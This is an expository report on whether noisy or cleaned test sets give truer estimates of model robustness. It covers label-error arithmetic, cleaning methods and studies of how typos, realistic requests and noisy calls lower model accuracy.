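# Noisy and cleaned test sets: which gives the truer estimate of a model's robustness?

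## Two kinds of noise and the argument for leaving test data uncleaned

A test set is a collection of examples, separate from the training data, on which people measure how often a machine-learning model gives the right answer. Each example has an input, which the model receives, and a label, which is the answer counted as correct. Either can be faulty. Some researchers would leave a test set as they collected it, because the data that users supply is faulty too. Others would correct or discard faulty examples before trusting any score. The choice matters especially for robustness, the degree to which a model stays accurate when its inputs get messier.

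*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) includes "book a flite from San Jose to NYC" among its examples of what people type to dialogue systems. A travel-booking model that receives this request has to identify what the user wants and pick out the details it needs to act on. The misspelling changes neither. The user wants a flight, with San Jose as the origin and NYC as the destination, and a model that answers otherwise has made a mistake.

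In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found another kind of flaw in GSM8K, a popular set of school-level maths word problems. In one problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each. Mr Sylas buys 40 more and spreads them evenly over "the twenty stalls", and the question asks how many cows are in eight of the stalls. With ten stalls, the answer is 192. With twenty stalls of 20 cows each, it is 176. If ten of the twenty stalls were empty at the start, the answer depends on which eight are counted. The problem contains no typos, but whatever answer the key gives, a model that gives a different one has not clearly made a mistake.

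### Input noise, label noise and ambiguous items

Input noise is messiness in what the model receives, such as typos, blur, slang or missing fields. Label noise means wrong entries in the answer key. The label error rate, ρ, is the share of test items with a wrong label, and the label accuracy is q = 1 − ρ. Inputs and labels can be clean or noisy independently, so there are four combinations.

| | Right label | Wrong label |
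|---|---|---|
| **Clean input** | "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", labelled as a flight booking | A tidy word problem that mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are; the key has 2 |
| **Messy input** | "book a flite from San Jose to NYC", labelled as a flight booking | The same mistyped request, labelled as a hotel search |

Vendrow and colleagues found the cookie problem in SVAMP, another set of school problems, where the answer key apparently gives the number of cookies in a bag. The hotel label is a made-up example.

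In practice the two kinds of noise often occur together, because a messy input is harder to label. Gala's *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision* lists cropping, blur and low contrast among the causes of uncertain and wrong image labels, because the picture no longer shows enough for an annotator to decide. The two kinds can also occur separately. Sengupta and colleagues added noise to labeled requests while keeping the labels intact. For several kinds of noise, trained annotators reworded only the text around important details such as city names. For misspellings, the researchers replaced 15% of the words with errors from a public list of human misspellings.

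Some wrong labels are random slips, such as a worker clicking the wrong button, and could land on any item. Others are systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a model can learn. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) gives an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where an annotator is more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. Some patterns come from the list of classes itself. Gala points out that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so annotators must choose between two names for much the same thing.

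Some items can't be corrected because they are ambiguous, meaning that careful annotators find no single right answer. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would say no, though pedants and some regulators have said yes. Bowman and Dahl distinguish such legitimate disagreement from careless mislabelling and from instructions too vague to make any answer clearly correct. The stalls problem is a writing fault, since its author presumably meant one specific number of stalls.

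Counting votes is not enough to tell an ambiguous item from a mislabelled one, because a lone dissenter may have a good reason or may have misread the text. *VariErr NLI* (2024) addresses this problem for textual inference, the task in the burrito example. Annotators had to explain each label they gave, and judgements of whether each explanation was valid were then used to separate errors from plausible differences in reading.

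### How people make gold labels, and what cleaning involves

Gold labels are labels that researchers treat as correct after expert review or agreement among annotators. Usually, several crowd workers label the same item and the majority decides. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, report that many datasets were labeled by majority vote, including the sentiment dataset SST, the inference dataset MNLI, and medical datasets labeled by radiologists or sonographers.

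When annotators choose between two possible answers and err independently and equally often on every item, the majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, where q is the probability that a single label is right. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and the majority of five 94.2%. But Dorner and Hardt note that extra votes add nothing if all annotators get the same items right and the same items wrong.

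Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, tested the reliability of such votes by repeating them. Five new workers voted on each item in nine sets whose labels Northcutt and colleagues had suspected were wrong. They scored the match between the new and old majorities on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For three sets, all of them text, the score was effectively 0. These items were unusually hard, so the finding does not show that majority votes are unreliable in general. In a small pilot with more experienced workers, reliability improved for every set tested.

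Expert review costs more and is not always conclusive. Gala cites an audit in which a board-certified dermatologist examined 504 randomly chosen photographs of skin conditions and judged 69.0% diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% wrongly labelled. Another 19.2% might have matched their labels, but only further tests could have settled it. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a similar review of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Reviewers passed 668 unchanged and 1,143 after revision, and marked the other 689 as uncertain.

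Few teams can afford to have people re-examine every item, so many now use models to select labels that may be wrong. Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning, which estimates from a classifier's predicted probabilities how often annotators confuse each class with each other class, and so how many labels are probably wrong. It then selects that many items, starting with those where the classifier's probability for another label most exceeds its probability for the published one. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each selected item, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. On average across the datasets, they rejected 51% of the selected labels, so selection alone did not show whether a label was wrong.

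Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several large language models and inspected by hand every item on which at least one model missed the published answer. This method misses bad questions on which all the models agree with the key, so its error count is a lower bound. Similar reviews have since covered the hardest benchmarks. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark.

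Once reviewers have found a faulty item, they can do one of three things with it, and cleaning covers them all:

- **Relabel.** The question stands and only the key changes. The cookie problem gets 14 in place of 2.
- **Rewrite.** The question itself changes. Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 FrontierMath problems.
- **Remove.** The item leaves the test set. Vendrow and colleagues removed the stalls problem along with every other badly written question they found, because many had no simple repair. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets that removed 3,634 of 69,168 items. The share ran from 0.6% in one set to 18.2% in another.

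A single clean-up usually involves both kinds of noise. Northcutt and colleagues hired workers who rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels. For 1,428 of those, a majority chose the same replacement. For the rest, the workers could not agree, or thought that both candidate labels applied, or that neither did, and the researchers excluded those images when scoring models on the cleaned set.

A model therefore has two scores. Its original accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels as first published. Its corrected accuracy is the share that match the labels after cleaning.

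### Robustness, and three uses of a test

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, adopts an international definition of robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The definition doesn't specify which circumstances, or how much loss is too much. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, make it usable by asking for four specifications: what should stay stable, what may change, how far it may change, and how large a loss is tolerable. For the booking assistant, one might require that accuracy fall by no more than two points when users misspell up to 15% of their words. Meeting that requirement would not show that the assistant is robust for users who write in Portuguese. In this report, robustness means accuracy that holds up on messy or shifted inputs. Shifted inputs include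 those from a source unlike the training data, such as a new hospital's X-ray machines.

Researchers also use "robustness" to mean a training method's ability to produce a good model from data with wrong labels. The literature on this is large, and one survey, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), defines label noise in terms of training samples. Northcutt and colleagues recount that some of this work concluded that label noise is not a major concern because deep networks cope with it well. That conclusion applies to training labels and does not carry over to test labels, because a wrong test label changes the model's measured score but not the model itself.

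People also want different things from a test. Suppose model A gets 92% of well-typed requests right and 80% of mistyped ones, while model B gets 90% and 86%. A company deciding whether either model is good enough to release to customers needs the absolute scores. If it has already decided to use one of them, it needs only the ranking, which here depends on the inputs, because A leads on well-typed requests and B on mistyped ones. An engineer who wants to know how much messy typing lowers accuracy needs the robustness gap, which is accuracy on ordinary data minus accuracy on harder, messier or shifted data, and is 12 points for A and 4 for B.

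We may learn little about one of these quantities from evidence about another. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives the example of ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the leading ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets.

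### The argument for uncleaned data, and the case against it

The argument for leaving test data alone joins claims that different researchers have defended separately:

1. Data in use is messier than curated data.
2. Cleaning removes hard cases and so flatters models.
3. Wrong labels hurt all models alike, so comparisons between models survive.

Therefore uncleaned data gives the truer estimate of a model's robustness.

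Sengupta and colleagues give a reason for premise (1). Models had passed 95% accuracy on ATIS and SNIPS, the two standard collections of requests in their field, but both collections are clean, while the requests a working dialogue service receives are full of abbreviations, odd capitals and misspellings. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that matched certified eye specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand, because staff there had taken them in poor light. NIST therefore asks developers to measure accuracy on realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

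Premise (2) draws on work about disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five people judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. The five were unanimous on about 43% of the tweets and split three to two on about 28%. One of the split cases reads "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". Leonardelli and colleagues inspected the splits and attributed most of them to real differences of interpretation rather than carelessness, often over rhetorical questions or remarks that needed more context. A cleaning rule that kept only unanimous items would discard more than half of this collection, including the tweets on which a moderation system most needs testing. The researchers recommend including more ambiguous cases in future datasets, especially test sets.

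Dorner and Hardt give the most developed support for premise (3). They ask how to allocate a fixed number of labels to find the better of two classifiers on a yes-or-no task. Under their theorem, it is better to collect one unchecked label for each of many items than several labels for each of fewer items. Random label errors shrink the better model's expected lead by a factor of 2q − 1 but do not reverse it. Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, chiefly when label errors systematically favour the worse model.

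The argument for cleaning test data starts from errors in the labels. Bowman and Dahl hold that the labels of test examples "should be reliably correct", since a benchmark with careless labels no longer measures the skill it was built to test. *HLE-Verified* adds that even a small share of flawed items can distort a score, particularly when the flaws are not spread at random. Northcutt and colleagues warn that some models reproduce systematic label errors more faithfully than others, so practitioners who rely on the published labels can end up deploying the wrong model. According to Vendrow and colleagues, once scores level off, developers blame the remaining errors on label noise and leave real failures unexamined. None of these objections is to messy inputs. Bowman and Dahl want a test set to reflect the full range of language that people use in its domain.

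## What wrong labels do to a score and to a robustness gap

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them, so that ρ = 10%. A model truly gets 900 questions right, and the key is wrong equally often on the questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. Then 90 of the model's 900 right answers count as mistakes, which leaves 810. The key is also wrong on 10 of the 100 questions the model gets wrong. Because each question has only two possible answers, the model's answers to those 10 match the key and count as correct. The model therefore scores 820 out of 1,000, or 82%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

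If a is the true accuracy, then in general

measured accuracy = (1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a.

Before any cleaning, measured accuracy is the same as original accuracy. The formula requires the model's errors to be independent of the label errors, so that an item is equally likely to be mislabelled whether or not the model gets it wrong. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, begin with this assumption and also assume that the mislabelling rate is known.

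When two models are scored on the same test set, the first ρ cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, which is Dorner and Hardt's 2q − 1. At ρ = 10%, a true five-point lead is measured as four points. At ρ = 50%, every model scores 50%.

Label errors distort the scores of very accurate models most, because they can outnumber the models' own errors. Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that spam labels from user feedback or outside adjudicators are wrong more often than the best filters. If a filter errs on 1% of emails and the labels err on 3%, the filter's measured error rate is 3.9%. Halving its true error rate lowers the measured rate only to 3.5%.

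With more than two classes, a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong label by luck. If there are K classes and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = (1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a)/(K − 1).

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the last term is negligible, and the 90% model scores 81%. With any number of classes, a perfect model scores 1 − ρ because it disagrees with every wrong label, so 1 − ρ appears to be the maximum score.

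### False, shrunken and hidden gaps

Label error rates vary a lot between test sets. Northcutt and colleagues estimated them at 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. A robustness gap compares two test sets, so a difference in their label error rates can be mistaken for a difference in how well the model performs on them. The table applies the two-class formula to four cases.

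| Case | True accuracy, curated and messy | ρ, curated and messy | Measured accuracy | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gap | 90% and 90% | 2% and 10% | 88.4% and 82.0% | 0 | 6.4 |
| Shrunken gap | 90% and 80% | 10% and 10% | 82.0% and 74.0% | 10 | 8 |
| Exaggerated gap | 90% and 80% | 2% and 10% | 88.4% and 74.0% | 10 | 14.4 |
| Hidden gap | 90% and 83.3% | 10% and 2% | 82.0% and 82.0% | 6.7 | 0 |

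In the first case the model is exactly as good on messy inputs as on curated ones, yet it appears to lose 6.4 points. Subtracting one measured score from the other gives the general rule:

measured gap = (1 − 2ρ_messy) × true gap + (ρ_messy − ρ_curated) × (2a_curated − 1).

The second term has nothing to do with robustness, and it grows with the model's accuracy. If 2% of the labels are wrong in one set and 10% in the other, a model that is truly 70% accurate on both sets shows a false gap of 3.2 points, while one that is 99% accurate on both shows a gap of 7.8 points. The more accurate model therefore looks less robust, even though neither model does worse on messy inputs.

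Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, chose shifted test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed to include only correctly labelled images, so that an ideal model would show no substantial gap. One was ImageNet-V2, a later replica of the ImageNet test set on which models do worse. Reviewers missed many errors, but Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports a lower label error rate for ImageNet-V2 (11.9%) than for ImageNet (15.7%), using relabellings with similar procedures. Extra label errors in the replica are therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

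The measured gap is likely to shrink in tests that reuse old images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 12% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong, and point out that ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted copies of its images, inherits them. A blurred copy has the same label as its original, so ρ is the same for the original and corrupted images. If the errors are independent, the measured gap is too small.

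### Uniform, class-dependent and item-dependent errors

How far the formula holds depends on how the errors arise. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, define three models of label noise:

- **Uniform noise.** Every item has the same chance of a wrong label, and each wrong class is equally likely.
- **Class-dependent noise.** The chances depend on the item's true class. For each pair of classes, such as tigers and cheetahs, there is a fixed probability that an item of the first gets the label of the second.
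- **Item-dependent noise.** The chances also depend on the item itself and on who labels it. A blurred tiger is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one, and a zoologist is less likely to give it one.

The formula is exact for uniform noise but can fail when the noise depends on the class. Suppose half the items are truly "yes" and half "no", and the key is wrong on 5% of the "yes" items and 15% of the "no" items, for an average of 10%. Two models are each 90% accurate, but one makes all its mistakes on "yes" items and the other on "no" items. The first scores 81% and the second 83%, while the formula gives 82% for both.

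Item-dependent noise is the most realistic of the three. Gu and colleagues compared simulated labels with about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, after raising the share of human errors to match the simulations. At the lowest noise level, the distance from the human labels was 0.207 for uniform noise, 0.196 for class-dependent noise and 0.180 for item-dependent noise, where 0 means identical distributions. The order was the same at the two higher levels, though the differences were never large. Gu and colleagues simulated item-dependent noise with the mistakes of trained models, so the result also suggests that models and people tend to mislabel the same items.

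That overlap matters because a model gains a point whenever it gives the same wrong answer as the key. In the example of 1,000 questions, the key and the model each have 100 errors. The model scores 80% if its errors are on different questions from the key's, and 100% if it gives the key's wrong answer on all 100. The ceiling of 1 − ρ holds only for a model that is always right, and a model that has learned the annotators' errors can exceed it.

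Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, measured this directly. They trained language models on data with wrong labels, then scored them on clean test labels and on test labels with the same kind of errors. Two datasets were reviews with errors added to the labels. The other two were versions of a set of tweets labeled with each word's part of speech. For one version, the researchers used dissenting answers from individual crowd workers as labels until 5% of the labels were wrong. For the other, they used the crowd's majority vote, which disagreed with expert labels on 20.46% of the words. The table also shows the results of the formulas above for each true accuracy.

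| Test labels | ρ | True accuracy | Formula | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 5% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 5% | 91.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Tweets, individual dissent | 5% | 92.8% | 88.2% | 89.3% |
| Tweets, crowd majority | 20.46% | 82.0% | about 65% | 89.3% |

The formula is close for the film reviews and falls short by one or two points in the next two rows. It fails for the crowd-majority labels, where the model scored 89.3%, well above the supposed ceiling of 79.5%. The model had learned the crowd's mistakes in training, and repeating them counted as correct on the test. Its score was 7.3 points lower when the same tweets were graded against the experts' labels.

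The tweets are an extreme case, but ImageNet shows the same effect. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, by Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), trained annotators relabeled 31,250 ImageNet images, and about 13.8% of the original labels proved wrong. A model that gave only correct labels would therefore match 86.2% of the originals, but EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, matched 90.1%. The paper also reports how often each model was right under both sets of labels. These figures imply that, where the original label was wrong and the image showed some other ImageNet class, EVA-02 gave the wrong original label about 61% of the time. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that takes text and images, did so about 38% of the time. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would do so about 0.1% of the time.

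Some of this agreement arises because look-alike classes are easy to confuse, so a model can make the same mistakes as annotators without ever seeing their labels, but training seems to add to it. The more a model depended on ImageNet's training data, the less its accuracy improved under the new labels. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02's stayed at about 90%. The new scoring is also more lenient, since it accepts any ImageNet class that the annotators found in the image, but it was applied to both models, so the wrong labels had lowered GPT-4o's score by several points and EVA-02's by almost nothing.

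### Working back to the true accuracy

When ρ is known and the errors are independent, we can turn the two-class formula around:

a = (measured accuracy − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

When there are many classes, dividing the measured accuracy by 1 − ρ is close enough. In the false-gap example, 88.4% with ρ = 2% and 82.0% with ρ = 10% both give 90%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 1 − 2ρ magnifies chance variation in the score. In *Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning*, Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues give a toy example with five items and workers who err 20% of the time. The model is right on four items but matches the workers' labels on three. The formula raises the measured accuracy from 60% to 67%, but the true accuracy is 80%. Dolatshah and colleagues prove that their own estimator, which also handles unequal error rates, is right on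 average, but they also show that its error grows without limit as the workers' error rate approaches one half.

Lam and Stork express the loss as the number of noisily labelled items worth one perfectly labelled item, and conclude that this number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates. For a 90% accurate model, comparing the variances of the two estimates gives about 1.2 items at ρ = 2% and 2.6 at ρ = 10%. If clean labels cost ten times as much, noisy labels give a more precise estimate for the same money, provided ρ is known and the errors are independent.

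An error in our estimate of ρ causes an error in the corrected score. If ρ is really 10% but we believe it is 8%, we convert the measured 82% to 88.1%. If we believe it is 12%, we get 92.1%. A few points of uncertainty about ρ can therefore make the corrected score uncertain by more than the size of a small robustness gap.

The same correction has become common for tests in which a language model acts as judge and marks other models' answers right or wrong. A judge may pass bad answers more often than it fails good ones, so there are two rates to estimate. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the judge passes and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the estimate

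a = (pass rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

with q₀ and q₁ measured on a smaller set of answers that people have marked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. When q₀ and q₁ both equal 1 − ρ, it reduces to the two-class formula above. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. It also notes that using one pair of rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them.

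The inversion fails in a similar way for a fixed answer key if some models share the key's errors. For the crowd-majority tweets, it gives a true accuracy of 112%, which is clearly impossible. For the Amazon reviews, it gives 92.8%, which is plausible but higher than the true accuracy of 91.0%.

Lam and Stork also derive bounds on the true error rate when the labeller and the classifier are not independent. Such bounds can be wide. A wrong label affects only whether its own item is marked correct, so the true and measured accuracies differ by at most ρ. If the model scores 82.0% on messy inputs with ρ = 10%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 72.0% to 92.0%. If it scores 88.4% on the other set with ρ = 2%, the range is 86.4% to 90.4%. Its true accuracy on messy inputs could therefore be anywhere from 18.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher than on the other set. Without some knowledge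 of how the labelling errors overlap with the model's errors, we can't tell whether the model does better or worse on messy inputs.

### Faulty labels inside robustness tests

One kind of robustness test measures whether a model declines, as it should, to classify images that contain none of the classes it was trained on. For a classifier trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, researchers collect images that supposedly show none of them and count the false positives, meaning the images that the model classifies anyway. The label on each image is the claim that it shows none of those classes.

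Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets of this kind. Among the clear cases, 59.5% of the images in a set called Places did contain an ImageNet class, as did 57.0% in Species, 20.2% in ImageNet-O and 2.5% in a set of plant photographs. Some errors came from the choice of categories. Places included hayfields, for example, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other images, the ImageNet object was incidental. One picture showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges, which are, in the background. A strong model recognised the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as a false positive. A weaker model labelled the picture a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which the test counted as a correct rejection.

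Removing the faulty images cut the strong model's false positive rate on Species by 25.6 percentage points with one detection method and 33.2 with another, and on Places by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The model was much better at the task than its original scores indicated, and the faulty images had also hidden part of the difference between the methods. The counts of faulty images depend on a strict definition, under which even a background object disqualifies an image. Judging images only by their main subject would yield fewer faults, though the hayfields would still count. Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a replacement, NINCO, and checked each of its 5,879 images themselves.

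Other robustness tests accumulate wrong labels because their builders, to make the test hard, often keep the images that existing models get wrong. A correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong, so this selection favours mislabelled images. Guo measured the effect with 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. Mislabelled images made up 11.1% of the whole set and 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed. Guo's counts imply that keeping only the images all 66 missed would retain about 21% of the mislabelled images and 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones.

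ImageNet-Hard kept images that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also started from model failures, but people then selected clear images by hand. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a 200-image sample from ImageNet-A, about the same as in ImageNet, but could not decide on 60 of the images.

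Wrong labels can also change a conclusion about which kind of model is robust. Researchers often report effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a hard set minus the accuracy expected from its score on ordinary ImageNet. Guo calculated it on ImageNet-Hard for 22 models that, like CLIP, match images with text and were not trained on ImageNet's labels. They averaged 3.7 points below expectation with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels. The change of sign is less secure than it looks, because two language models supplied the corrections for about half of the images. On the half that people had relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but stayed negative. Both halves suggest that the original labels had made these models look less robust than they are. Guo's untested explanation is that CLIP chose the images, so the wrong labels that got through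 may be the ones that most lower similar models' scores.

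## Messy inputs with correct labels: does real data reveal failures that curated data hides?

Supporters of testing on uncleaned data start from the premise that data in use is messier than curated data. This matters for robustness only if models do worse on messy inputs. Comparing scores on two unrelated test sets can't show whether they do, because a difference in label error rates can look like a difference in robustness. It is better to test a model on tidy and messy versions of the same items, with the same correct answer for both versions.

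In 2021, Sengupta and colleagues added noise to the ATIS and SNIPS test requests while keeping the labels correct. They chose seven kinds of noise common in a commercial service: misspellings, abbreviations, capitals, stray punctuation, synonyms, paraphrases and changed word forms. Software produced misspelled and all-capitals versions of every test request. Annotators wrote the other versions, for roughly 100 to 240 requests per kind of noise, without changing the labelled details, so the original labels still applied. They skipped requests they could not change naturally. Specialists then checked a quarter of each set to make sure at least 95% of the examples were realistic.

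The model, a version of the 2018 language model BERT, had to identify the intent of each request and mark the words that gave its details, a task called slot filling. The F1 score for slot filling combines the share of the model's marks that are correct with the share of the true details it found. On the noisy requests, the model's intent accuracy fell by 13.5% on average and its slot F1 by 18.9 points.

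Much of the drop in performance came from capital letters, which cut intent accuracy on SNIPS from about 98% to 23% and slot F1 from about 97 to 5. BERT did not recognise fully capitalised words and split them into pieces, such as "W", "O", "U" and "LD" for "WOULD", which it could not connect with any intent. The other kinds of noise hardly changed intent accuracy on SNIPS, but on ATIS synonyms lowered it by 19.8% and paraphrases by 18.6%, because the model had learned to rely on single words. For example, when "plane" replaced "flight", the model classified the request as a question about aircraft.

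Most of these failures were easy to repair. Sengupta and colleagues retrained the model with automatically generated noise of all seven kinds, and intent accuracy on the noisy requests rose by 10.8% and slot F1 by 15 points. Intent accuracy on the capitalised SNIPS requests returned to 98.6%. On the clean requests, the original and retrained models scored within about a point of each other, so a developer with only the clean test would have no reason to prefer the retrained model.

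### Do current models still fail?

Later models may not share BERT's weaknesses, and old robustness tests can stop being informative. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models on commonly used language datasets, then tested them on data from other sources. For 14 pairs of datasets, at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary data and lost no more than three points on the other source. Other tests still exposed large failures. ANLI, for example, contains examples that people wrote to fool models. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary textual inference, the best score on its hardest part was 49.6%.

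Typos still cause errors in much newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words in four reasoning tests to a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. Accuracy fell for every model they tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which lost more when it reasoned at length before answering. In the smaller models, adding "um" or "you know" did almost no harm, although it made the prompt longer. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to typos breaking familiar words into rare fragments, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. This resembles BERT's trouble with capitals. Running a spell-checker first did not reliably restore accuracy.

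Larger models' scores tend to drop less on messy inputs. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages. With typos in 10% of the words, the smallest of Google's Gemma models lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%, though the Qwen models showed no such trend. Typos lowered scores only a little on textual inference but a lot on mathematical reasoning.

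Real requests differ from curated ones in how much information they give, as well as in spelling. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with the task descriptions in two versions of SWE-bench, a popular test of whether an agent can fix bugs and add features in real software. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Kim and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite 381 benchmark tasks in the developers' style, leaving out the same kinds of information. They kept the software and the automated checks on the agent's solution the same.

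All seven models solved fewer tasks from the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second. Casual wording explained little of the drop. When Kim and colleagues changed only the style, success on bug fixes did not change on average, and success on feature requests fell by 1.8 points, which was within the range of chance. When they removed the statement of how the program should behave, success on bug fixes fell by 8 points. Removing the steps for reproducing the bug and the details of the user's system made little difference.

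This experiment also shows that changing the input can affect the label. The automated checks still test for the behaviour in the original description, but an agent that never received that description might write a sensible fix that fails them. Some of the 8-point loss may therefore come from requests that had become ambiguous. That loss would still matter to a developer who wanted the original behaviour, but it would not mean that the agent had misread the request.

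*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight, in phone calls with simulated customers. An agent succeeded if it left the company's database in the right state and told the customer the required information. The clean calls had American accents and no background noise. The realistic calls added other accents, street noise, lost fragments of sound and interruptions.

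| Study and task | Model | Clean | Messy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: four reasoning tests, 10% of words mistyped | GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% | 9.3 |
| | GPT-5.4, reasoning at length | 90.5% | 75.8% | 14.7 |
| Kim and colleagues: coding tasks, realistic requests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| | MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 |
| Ray and colleagues: customer service calls, realistic sound and interruptions | xAI's voice agent | 51% | 38% | 13 |
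| | Google's voice agent | 31% | 26% | 5 |

We can infer both scores for Google's agent from the ranges and losses that Ray and colleagues report. It had the lowest score on the realistic calls, but its score fell the least when the calls became realistic. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026), a review of tests like this one, distinguishes accuracy under noise from sensitivity to noise, which we can estimate only by comparing the results with those from a matched clean condition. A test with only messy calls would show that Google's agent fails often, but not that noise causes few of its failures.

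We can't attribute the gap between speech and text to messy inputs. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in writing, far more than any voice agent did even on clean calls, but it is a different model and can reason for as long as necessary before replying.

The drops have therefore persisted into 2026, at least in these models. Kim and colleagues note that they did not test the leading systems of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, and the strongest models may show smaller drops.

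### Natural and artificial noise

Most of these researchers used artificial noise. This let them keep the correct answer fixed, but artificial noise may be harder or easier for a model than real noise.

Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of typos. The first made random changes to letters. The second was their own program, which imitates slips on a real keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key. The third was real typos from Wikipedia's edit history. English readers judged about 10 of 15 sentences from the keyboard program natural, against about 5 of 15 with random changes. The table shows the accuracy of one small Gemma model on school maths problems.

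| Share of words with typos | Random changes | Imitated keyboard slips | Errors from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 40% | 26.0% | 42.7% | 36.2% |
| 70% | 12.0% | 38.8% | 16.4% |

On these problems, random changes did the most harm at every level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle human-like errors better because their training data contains similar ones. But in a reading comprehension test with typos in 70% of the words, the Wikipedia errors did more harm than the random changes.

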